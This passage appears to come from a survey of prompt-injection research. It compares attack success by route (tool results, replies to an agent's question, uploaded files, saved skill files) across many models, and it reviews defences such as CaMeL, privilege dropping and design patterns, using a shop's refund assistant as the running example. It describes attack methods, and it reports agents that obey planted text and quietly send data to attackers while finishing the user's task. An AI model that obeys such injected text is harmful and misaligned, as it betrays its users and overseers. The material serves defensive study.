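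Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *ASPI*, studied what happens when an agent asks its user a question and the answer contains an attack. They built 728 scenarios from AgentDojo by deleting one necessary detail from each request. For example, "When is my next Yoga Class?" became "When is my next Class?", so the agent had to ask which class. The reply contained both the missing word and the attacker's instruction.

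They compared this with an attack in a tool result and with an attack in the user's own message. These are the success rates for seven of the ten models, in per cent:

| Model | Tool result, complete request | Tool result, after a question | Reply to the agent's question | User's original message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 54.0 |
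| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 66.3 |
| o3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 34.0 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2 | 7.4 | 35.7 | 84.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 63.1 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4 | 50.9 | 77.3 | 65.5 |

The high figures in the last column partly reflect correct behaviour. One of the attacker's goals was to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris, which an agent should do if its user asks. The column therefore mostly measures how willing a model is to do the task for someone entitled to request it. The danger is that someone else's words could get into the user's message.

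The last column is more useful as a baseline for the others. o3 followed instructions in a reply as often as those in the user's message, so it seems to have given the reply the same authority as the user. Claude Opus 4.7 followed instructions in the user's message 75.7 per cent of the time, but those in the reply only 2.2 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2 followed instructions in tool results as often as the user's. A channel's authority therefore depends heavily on the model, probably because developers train their models to rank sources differently.

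The middle two columns cover only the 54 to 81 per cent of scenarios in which the model asked a question, while the other two cover all 728. This does not seem to have distorted the main result, since the ranking of the models by the success of attacks in replies was almost the same on the 68 tasks where all ten asked a question.

An attacker still needs a way to get text into the reply to the agent's question. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that a user might copy the answer from a document the attacker has altered, or that the agent might ask its question in a workplace chat where anyone can respond. At the shop, the assistant might ask a customer which kettle she means, and she might paste in a product description without reading all of it. The experiment measures what happens once the attacker's text is in the reply, but not how often it gets there.

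The wording of the attack also changed, although the goal stayed the same. For each reply, a model answered the agent's question and worked the attacker's goal into the answer, for example by presenting it as part of the same job or as a precondition. The rise from 1.8 to 34.0 per cent on o3 therefore reflects both a more trusted channel and text written to suit the conversation.

### Studies that rank the routes differently

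Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, also found that text had more influence when it was closer to the user's instructions. They attacked models that produce industrial paperwork, such as safety summaries and customs records. Over 3,000 trials, the attacks succeeded 73.2 per cent of the time when they were at the end of the prompt and 57.0 per cent when inside the source document.

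Watson and colleagues suggest that the end of the prompt may work better simply because it is closest to the reply. If so, the gap reflects position rather than the authority of the instructions, and moving the document to the end might remove it. The gap of 16 points is smaller than the differences between models and between types of attack. Success rates ranged from 10.7 per cent on a Claude Sonnet model to 89.7 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. Attempts to override the instructions worked 47.7 per cent of the time overall, while attempts to falsify a fact worked 74 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the task.

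The ordering was reversed for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people build with their own instructions, files and tools. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) tried to make custom GPTs misuse their tools, for example to produce a violent picture. The basic request worked in 40.5 per cent of cases when it was typed into the chat, 92.2 per cent when it was in another application that the GPT could read, and 95.4 per cent when it was in an uploaded file, which they call knowledge poisoning.

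The planted text was the same as the typed text, but the tester told the GPT to open the planted material and follow it, which gave it the user's authority. An innocent user would be unlikely to do this. In addition, a case counted as a success if any of its three tries worked.

Rewording the typed request closed most of the gap. The basic request worked in 62 of the 153 cases. Wu and colleagues then tried other versions on the remaining 91, and the best one worked in 69. An attacker who typed the basic request and then that version would have succeeded in 131 of the 153 cases, or 86 per cent, but would have needed up to six tries instead of three.

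Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacked a team of six agents that analyses financial documents. Direct attacks through user input succeeded 19 per cent of the time, and attacks through tool outputs succeeded 43 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence about the effect of the channel, because the direct attacks targeted the agent that coordinates the others, while most of the tool attacks targeted agents that fetch documents, run code or analyse data. Each kind of attack also used its own set of 50 payloads. Paul and Nandy also tested three older models and reported only the highest rate for each kind of attack, so the two rates may come from different models.

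| Study | Success by route | Same wording? | Same goal? | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakib and colleagues, average | Tool result 37.5%, tool description 31.5% | Yes | Yes | Perhaps how often the model met the text |
| Sehwag and colleagues, o3 | Tool result 1.8%, reply 34.0%, user message 33.5% | No | Yes | Whether the agent had asked a question |
| Watson and colleagues | Inside document 57.0%, end of prompt 73.2% | Same categories | Yes | Position in the prompt |
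| Wu and colleagues | Chat 40.5%, other application 92.2%, file 95.4% | Yes | Yes | The user's request to follow the text |
| Paul and Nandy | User input 19%, tool outputs 43% | No | No | The agent under attack, and possibly the model |

The user's message was the strongest route in ASPI and the weakest in the custom GPTs. One likely reason, which neither study tests, is that the attacks broke different people's rules. A user may order a hotel room, so an attacker gains a lot by speaking as the user. But speaking as the user helps little in getting violent pictures, because users can't waive OpenAI's rules against them, and defences against such requests probably concentrate on what users type. Wu and colleagues suggest that the GPTs' defences were weaker against instructions from other sources. If this explanation is right, the user's message can be the best route for an injection and the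 worst for a jailbreak.

The opposite orderings rule out a fixed ranking of routes, but the route could still matter. Almost all these routes lead into the prompt, so the comparisons address a narrower question than the original argument. The uploaded file is the closest to a store, but the tester told the GPT to open it, so the attack did not depend on a search finding it. None of the five studies includes an enforced parameter. The evidence for large differences between the three channels therefore comes more from how they work than from matched experiments.

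### The moment of delivery

The state of a conversation can change the result even when the channel stays the same. Sehwag and colleagues measure this by splitting the total change into two parts:

$$r_{\text{reply}} - r_{\text{tool}} = (r'_{\text{tool}} - r_{\text{tool}}) + (r_{\text{reply}} - r'_{\text{tool}}).$$

$r$ is a success rate, and the prime marks a tool attack that arrives after the agent has asked its question. The first bracket is the effect of having asked. The second is the combined effect of moving the attack from a tool result to the reply and changing its wording.

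On matched scenarios, o3 became 31.3 points more vulnerable in total, with −1.2 points from having asked a question and 32.5 from moving the attack from a tool result to the reply. DeepSeek V3.2 became 10.2 points more vulnerable, because asking made it 16.1 points more resistant to attacks in tool results but the move added 26.3 points. Asking made Gemini 3 Flash 5.0 points more vulnerable to attacks in tool results. The move usually had the larger effect, but the effect of having asked was too large to ignore.

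An agent may also finish its work before it meets the planted text. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested this on agents that alternate between reasoning and calling tools. In 20 scenarios, each designed around three tools, he placed an instruction in the result of the first tool, the second and so on. The success rate is the chance that the agent meets the text multiplied by the chance that it then follows it. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

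| Position of the planted text | Agent met it | Agent followed it once met | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 | 60% |
| Second tool result | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 | 20% |
| Third tool result | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 | 10% |

The rate was zero at the fourth and fifth positions, but the scenarios needed only three tools, so the agent reached those positions just five times in 40 trials. The fall from 60 to 20 per cent came mainly from agents that answered the user after one tool call. Agents that read the text also seemed less likely to follow it at later positions, though seven encounters at each position are too few to be sure.

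All these attacks used the same channel. Defining the channel as everything except the words, including position and the state of the conversation, would make the argument true almost by definition, and developers could no longer use it to decide which route to close. This is the risk in defending the argument by counting position as part of the channel, on the grounds that it is part of delivery.

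### Where wording and the model matter more

Rashidi also varied the style of the instruction while keeping it in the first tool result. A plain request succeeded in 5 of 20 trials, an authoritative instruction in 12, and one that gave the agent a new role in 15. He compared each style with the authoritative one and found no statistically significant difference. But wording probably did matter, even in this small experiment. By the same test, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the plain request and the new role about 4 times in 1,000, or about 2 times in 100 after allowing for the six possible pairs of styles.

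The model also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the planted text at any position, although in 9 of the 20 trials at the first position it called no tool and so never saw the text. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *INFUSE*, planting instructions in the files, settings and terminal output that agents read while doing computing tasks. Attack success rates ranged from 3.2 to 41.9 per cent across 19 models.

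Wording can even change how far an attack reaches, which is attributed to the channel in step 1 of the argument. The search fetches a stored text only if it resembles a question. If the reviewer in the brand X example also wrote about gifts, hard water and quiet kettles, the application might fetch the review for 500 requests instead of 200. At the same 30 per cent rate, the review would change 150 answers instead of 60, without the reviewer gaining any new access.

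The most serious problem for the argument is that access is often easy, as it is with inboxes and reviews. In ASPI, none of the 728 attacks in tool results worked on GPT-5.5 when the request was complete. Many people could put text in such a place, but they would still need wording that works. By the argument's own standard, that makes the wording the core of the attack. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that a determined attacker might find such wording, but finding it could be the hard part.

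### Attacks with several channels or no payload

Some attacks depend on several channels, with no single main one. In the combined attacks on safety training, using the prompt and the schema together succeeded much more often than using either alone. The toaster review passed through the document store, the customer's memory and a later prompt, and blocking any one of these would have prevented the wrong ticket. The attacker got in through the review page, but that may not be the best place to stop the attack, because the shop wants reviews.

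An ordinary programming grammar can also help an attacker even though it contains nothing hostile, and a schema that omits "cannot tell" can corrupt an answer without any attacker. The schema case shows how powerful the channel is, since the enforced parameter causes all the harm. But step 3 doesn't apply to it, because that step compares how hard it is to change hostile wording with how hard it is to gain access, and this case has no hostile wording.

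### The claim that survives

A narrower claim fits the evidence better. The channel limits who can attack, whom an attack can reach and how long it can continue. Within those limits, the wording, the model and the moment of delivery determine how often it succeeds. If an attack could reach at most $N$ requests through a channel, succeeds with probability $p$ on each, and costs $L$ each time it works, then

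$$\text{expected loss} = N p L \le N L.$$

Better wording can raise $p$, but never above 1. Suppose the shop receives 400 refund requests a month and the assistant can pay at most £100 on each. A review that the application could fetch for any of these requests could cost the shop up to £40,000 a month, or £2,000 if it worked only 5 per cent of the time. A false note in the memory of a customer who asks for three refunds a year could cost at most £300 a year, even if it worked every time, but it would rank as the worse problem if we compared only success rates.

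The channel therefore matters most to an attack when few people have access to it, as with the shop's schemas. Keeping outsiders away from the schemas removes the threat, whatever they would have written. Almost anyone can post a review, so the shop should assume that hostile text will get in and limit what a review can affect. The shop also has to test its own model on each route it leaves open, because a low attack success rate through tool results is poor evidence of the rate through tool descriptions or customers' replies.

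## Defences that follow content from one channel to another

Testing each channel separately can miss an attack that uses several, because content often moves from one channel to another inside an application. The false claim in the toaster review became a note in the customer's memory. Strict mode turns a tool supplier's schema into an enforced parameter, while the tool's description becomes prompt content. The model's reply also changes channel when the refund software treats it as a command.

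A check on one channel examines content only in the form it has there. A filter that looks for instructions in reviews would miss the toaster review's claim, and it would not run on the memory note made from that claim. The application therefore has to track where content came from as it moves between channels, check the final action regardless of what led to it, or do both.

### Files that carry an attack between sessions

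*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that travel through saved files. A skill is a package of instructions, code and other files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In the paper's main example, the attacker controls two skills. The first summarises customer support records, and its altered guide describes an extra upload as routine record-keeping. The agent writes that upload into the summary file as a pending action, but no data has leaked yet.

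In a new session, without the earlier conversation, the user asks the agent to submit the summary to the support portal. The second skill tells the agent to carry out any pending actions in the file, so the agent sends one copy to the portal and another to the attacker. Checks would find a finished summary in the first session and nothing unusual in the user's second request.

Liao and colleagues tested seven models on 270 such cases. The attacker achieved their goal in 64.7 per cent of runs, and the attack followed the intended path through the saved file in 50.2 per cent. In 53 per cent of runs the agent also finished the user's own task, so a user who checked only that task would not have noticed the attack. False facts travelled the whole path in 61.0 per cent of runs, compared with 49.5 per cent for planted instructions. These rates assume a powerful attacker, since the second skill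 told the agent to trust the file, and they do not show how often a poisoned file would work without that help.

The study also tested a defence with two parts. When the agent reads a saved file, software tells it which skills influenced the file and warns that requests in the file do not extend the user's authority. Before the agent acts, a second model compares the action with the user's request and the original documents, then gives advice that the agent may ignore. These are the results for GPT-5.3-Codex:

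| Defence | Attack success rate | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 85.6% |
| Provenance shown to the agent | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Review before each action | 25.9% | 95.2% |
| Both | 17.4% | 90.4% |

Showing provenance to the agent stopped only 11 more attacks out of 270, which could be due to chance because each case was run once. Leong's warning labels on memories had a similarly weak effect. The review accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, but the reviewing model could also consult the provenance records, so the table does not show that provenance is useless. Across three agents, the full defence cut the attack success rate from 69.5 to 10.9 per cent and took up about 40 per cent of the running time. The same model, GPT-5.4, reviewed the actions and judged the results, so it could have missed the same attacks in both roles. The attacks also did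 not adapt to the defence.

### Dropping the model's privileges

An application can avoid relying on a reviewing model by limiting what the agent may do after it reads someone's text. David C quotes a rule from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that reads email from strangers should have no tools that a stranger could not use. If a prompt contains text from $n$ people with privileges $P_1$ to $P_n$, a strict reading leaves the model only the privileges they all share:

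$$P_{\text{model}} = P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_n.$$

A customer may claim a refund on her own order, but a reviewer has no rights over anyone else's order. The assistant could therefore write the kettle ticket from the customer's message, the order record and the returns policy, but it could not write the ticket after a review had entered the prompt. The shop would have to answer questions about reviews in a separate request that cannot issue tickets.

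The rule does not depend on recognising an attack, but the lower privileges must follow the content. If the assistant saves a note after reading a review, the note must keep the reviewer's privileges, or the attacker will regain the customer's privileges when the note enters a later prompt. The rule also forbids some useful work, such as answering a stranger's email for an employee, because the assistant has to read the stranger's words and then use the employee's right to send mail.

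### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, makes some of this possible by giving two models different privileges. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it builds on his dual LLM pattern from 2023. The model that plans and can call tools never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools.

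Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to read reviews of her kettle and email her their advice on descaling. The planning model sees only her request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program, roughly:

```
reviews = search_reviews("kettle descaling")
advice = quarantined_model("Summarise the advice", reviews)
send_email(to=account_address, body=advice)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It puts the reviews in a variable that the planning model never reads, passes them to the quarantined model, and stores the summary in another variable. If a review contains an instruction to issue a refund, the instruction can change the summary but cannot add a refund call to the program.

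The interpreter also attaches labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The summary inherits its labels from the reviews. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might allow text from reviews in the body of an email but not in the recipient field. If the customer had asked the assistant to write to an address given in a review, the policy would block the email or require her approval.

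This check fixes a flaw in the dual LLM pattern. Without it, an attacker could get the quarantined model to return the wrong address, and the planner would send a private document there even though its plan was correct.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. CaMeL can therefore protect a customer from a reviewer, but not the shop from a customer who lies to get a refund.

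### CaMeL's results and its cost in completed tasks

CaMeL blocks nearly every attack in published tests, but it fails many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the full AgentDojo benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 attack-free tasks, while the rival completed 59.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much of this loss comes from the policies. They ran the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo three times each, with CaMeL's policies on and off. Some of the attacked runs did not finish, so the totals in the last column vary.

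| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Separating the plan from the data alone stopped about 99 per cent of the attacks. The policies stopped the rest, but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. These results probably understate the policies' value, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the user's task would never call. An attacker who tampered only with the data in permitted calls would get past the plan more often.

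CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested teams of agents on professional tasks, with CaMeL's policies off. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL's security benefit is also harder to measure on stronger models with fixed attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a separate benchmark even without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed.

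### When one agent's data becomes another's instruction

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that content can change channel between two agents even when both run CaMeL. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator gets the details from a database agent. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database, but neither agent's planning model reads it, so their plans do not change.

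The coordinator then puts the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent's planning model treats the whole request, including the attacker's order, as its user's words. It writes a plan to send the summary to Slack and email the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The receiving agent's planner can read the instructions but not the data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In their tests, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, the change reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points.

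### Six design patterns and what each forbids

CaMeL is one example of a more general approach. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action, each of which limits what the agent can do.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What hostile text may still do |
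|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Tool results going back to the model | A user's message may select the wrong action from a fixed list |
| Plan then execute | Tool results changing which tools run | Change the content passed to a planned tool |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document using tools or affecting how others are read | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The planner reading untrusted text, and the reader using tools | Put a false value in a planned call |
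| Code then execute | Departures from a program written in advance | Change the data the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The user's prompt staying in the context after the agent has acted on it | Distort the action or query made from that prompt |

CaMeL uses the code-then-execute pattern and adds labels. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues match the action selector and context minimisation to customer service chatbots, and map-reduce to product recommenders. The shop's assistant does both jobs, so it could use different patterns for each. For refunds, it could choose among "refund", "replace" and "escalate" without reading any reviews. For recommendations, a separate model call could score each review from 1 to 5 for how quiet the reviewer found the kettle, and software could take the median. A hostile review could then add one false score but not change how the model read the others.

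### Successors that check plans or recover lost tasks

If a policy check blocks a tool call only when the call is made, the work leading up to it may be wasted. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It turns the program into a diagram of every possible path and checks the diagram against rules. The shop could require staff approval before any refund above £100. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT shows it to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. Because the diagram allows loops to run any number of times, CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

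Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori to complete tasks that CaMeL's policies block. Its planner rehearses in a simulated environment before acting in the real one. The planner can also declare in advance that the program may use a particular piece of untrusted data, such as the account number in a bill the user wants to pay. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of the 1,296 runs that were attacked.

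*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which tracks permissions through a programming language's types, so a single agent can plan and read untrusted text in the same loop. It completes about as many tasks as CaMeL. The AgentDojo benchmark counted only one attack as successful, in which a review recommended a second hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the review to the user, which triggered the benchmark's text-matching test.

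### False data, wrong labels and tired approvers

Both successful attacks on Randori used a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The agent called the right tool, and the planner had permitted the use of the file. A label could record that the account number came from the file, but not whether the bill was genuine. Blocking all payments based on files would stop these attacks, but it would also block every legitimate task of that kind.

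Labels can also be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. Suppose a plan sets an order's status to "routine", then changes it to "suspicious" if the customer's secret fraud score is high. If the score is low, the status doesn't change and keeps its public label, even though "routine" reveals that the score was low. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* demonstrates a related leak, in which an injected answer makes a plan take different paths depending on private notes. Labels therefore have to follow the decisions in a program as well as the values it copies.

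When a policy cannot settle a case, the application can ask the user. Willison warns that people who are constantly asked for approval start agreeing to everything, and CaMeL's developers acknowledge this problem. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes an earlier design that asks users to authorise the use of untrusted data in tool calls and planning decisions, which could produce many requests. Shop staff who had to approve all 400 refund requests in a month would probably read each one less carefully than if they saw only the few above £100.

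### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

Users sometimes ask an agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. One banking task in AgentDojo, for example, is to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With policies off, CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool. The planner had never seen the file, but its program let whoever wrote the file choose the actions, which defeated the purpose of separating the two models.

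Planning ahead is also difficult when an agent controls a computer, because the screen's contents can't be known in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that its plans for this work averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About 24 of the 40 branches depended on a model's answer. If that answer comes from untrusted text, an attacker may be able to choose which branch runs, but not add a new one. The planner therefore has to make every branch safe, including those not expected to run.

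### Running the call that the checker approved

*Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) found that a checker and an executor can read the same tool call differently, so even a correct policy can fail. The paper's remedy is to parse each call once, keep only the fields in the approved schema, and give the executor that result instead of the original text. If the call crosses a network, the software also seals it so that nobody can alter it in transit. The shop's refund software should therefore pay the amount from the parsed ticket it checked, without reading the model's text again.

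### An audit of the shop's assistant

The shop can apply these methods by writing down, for each kind of content, who may supply it, what checks it, what it may affect and what record of it remains. The privileges below assume that refund requests and review questions go to the model separately.

| Content and channel | Permitted writer | Check | Privilege | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message (prompt content) | The signed-in customer | Login and ownership of the order | Request a remedy for her own order | Message, full prompt and reply |
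| System prompt and tool descriptions (prompt content) | The shop's developers, who rewrite suppliers' descriptions | Review of every change | Guide the model, but not override software limits | Version used in each request |
| Schemas and other settings (enforced parameters) | The shop's developers | Allow-list, with schemas selected by name | Fix the ticket's fields, with "escalate" always available | Version attached to each request |
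| Help pages (store) | Named staff | Approval by a second employee | Inform refunds and product advice | Author, approver and date |
| Reviews (store) | Buyers of the product | One review per order, excluded from refund requests | Inform product advice only | Account, order, date and answers that used the review |
| Customer's memory (store) | The customer, through her messages or settings | Fixed fields, with other sources rejected by software | Suggest a preferred remedy | Source message or setting, and date |

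The ticket needs its own check because the refund software acts on it. The software compares the ticket with the order record, rejects any amount above the price paid, and holds refunds above £100 for staff. It keeps the ticket, the result of each check and the name of any employee who approved the payment. It also logs failed tool calls, which can reveal an attacker.

The separation is hardest to maintain when a customer asks two things at once, such as whether a kettle often leaks and whether she can have a refund. The application should send the reviews to a model call that has no tools, and handle the refund in another call that receives only her message, the order, the policy and her stored preference. Software can then show her both answers together.

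The application must also leave the first answer out of the history it sends with any later refund request. Otherwise a reviewer's words could enter that request as part of the assistant's earlier reply. The drawback is that the customer would have to state her reason instead of saying "refund it for the reason you just gave".

These checks would stop a planted review from changing the refund, but would not detect a customer who falsely claims her kettle leaks. The shop could ask her to return the kettle before paying the £34.
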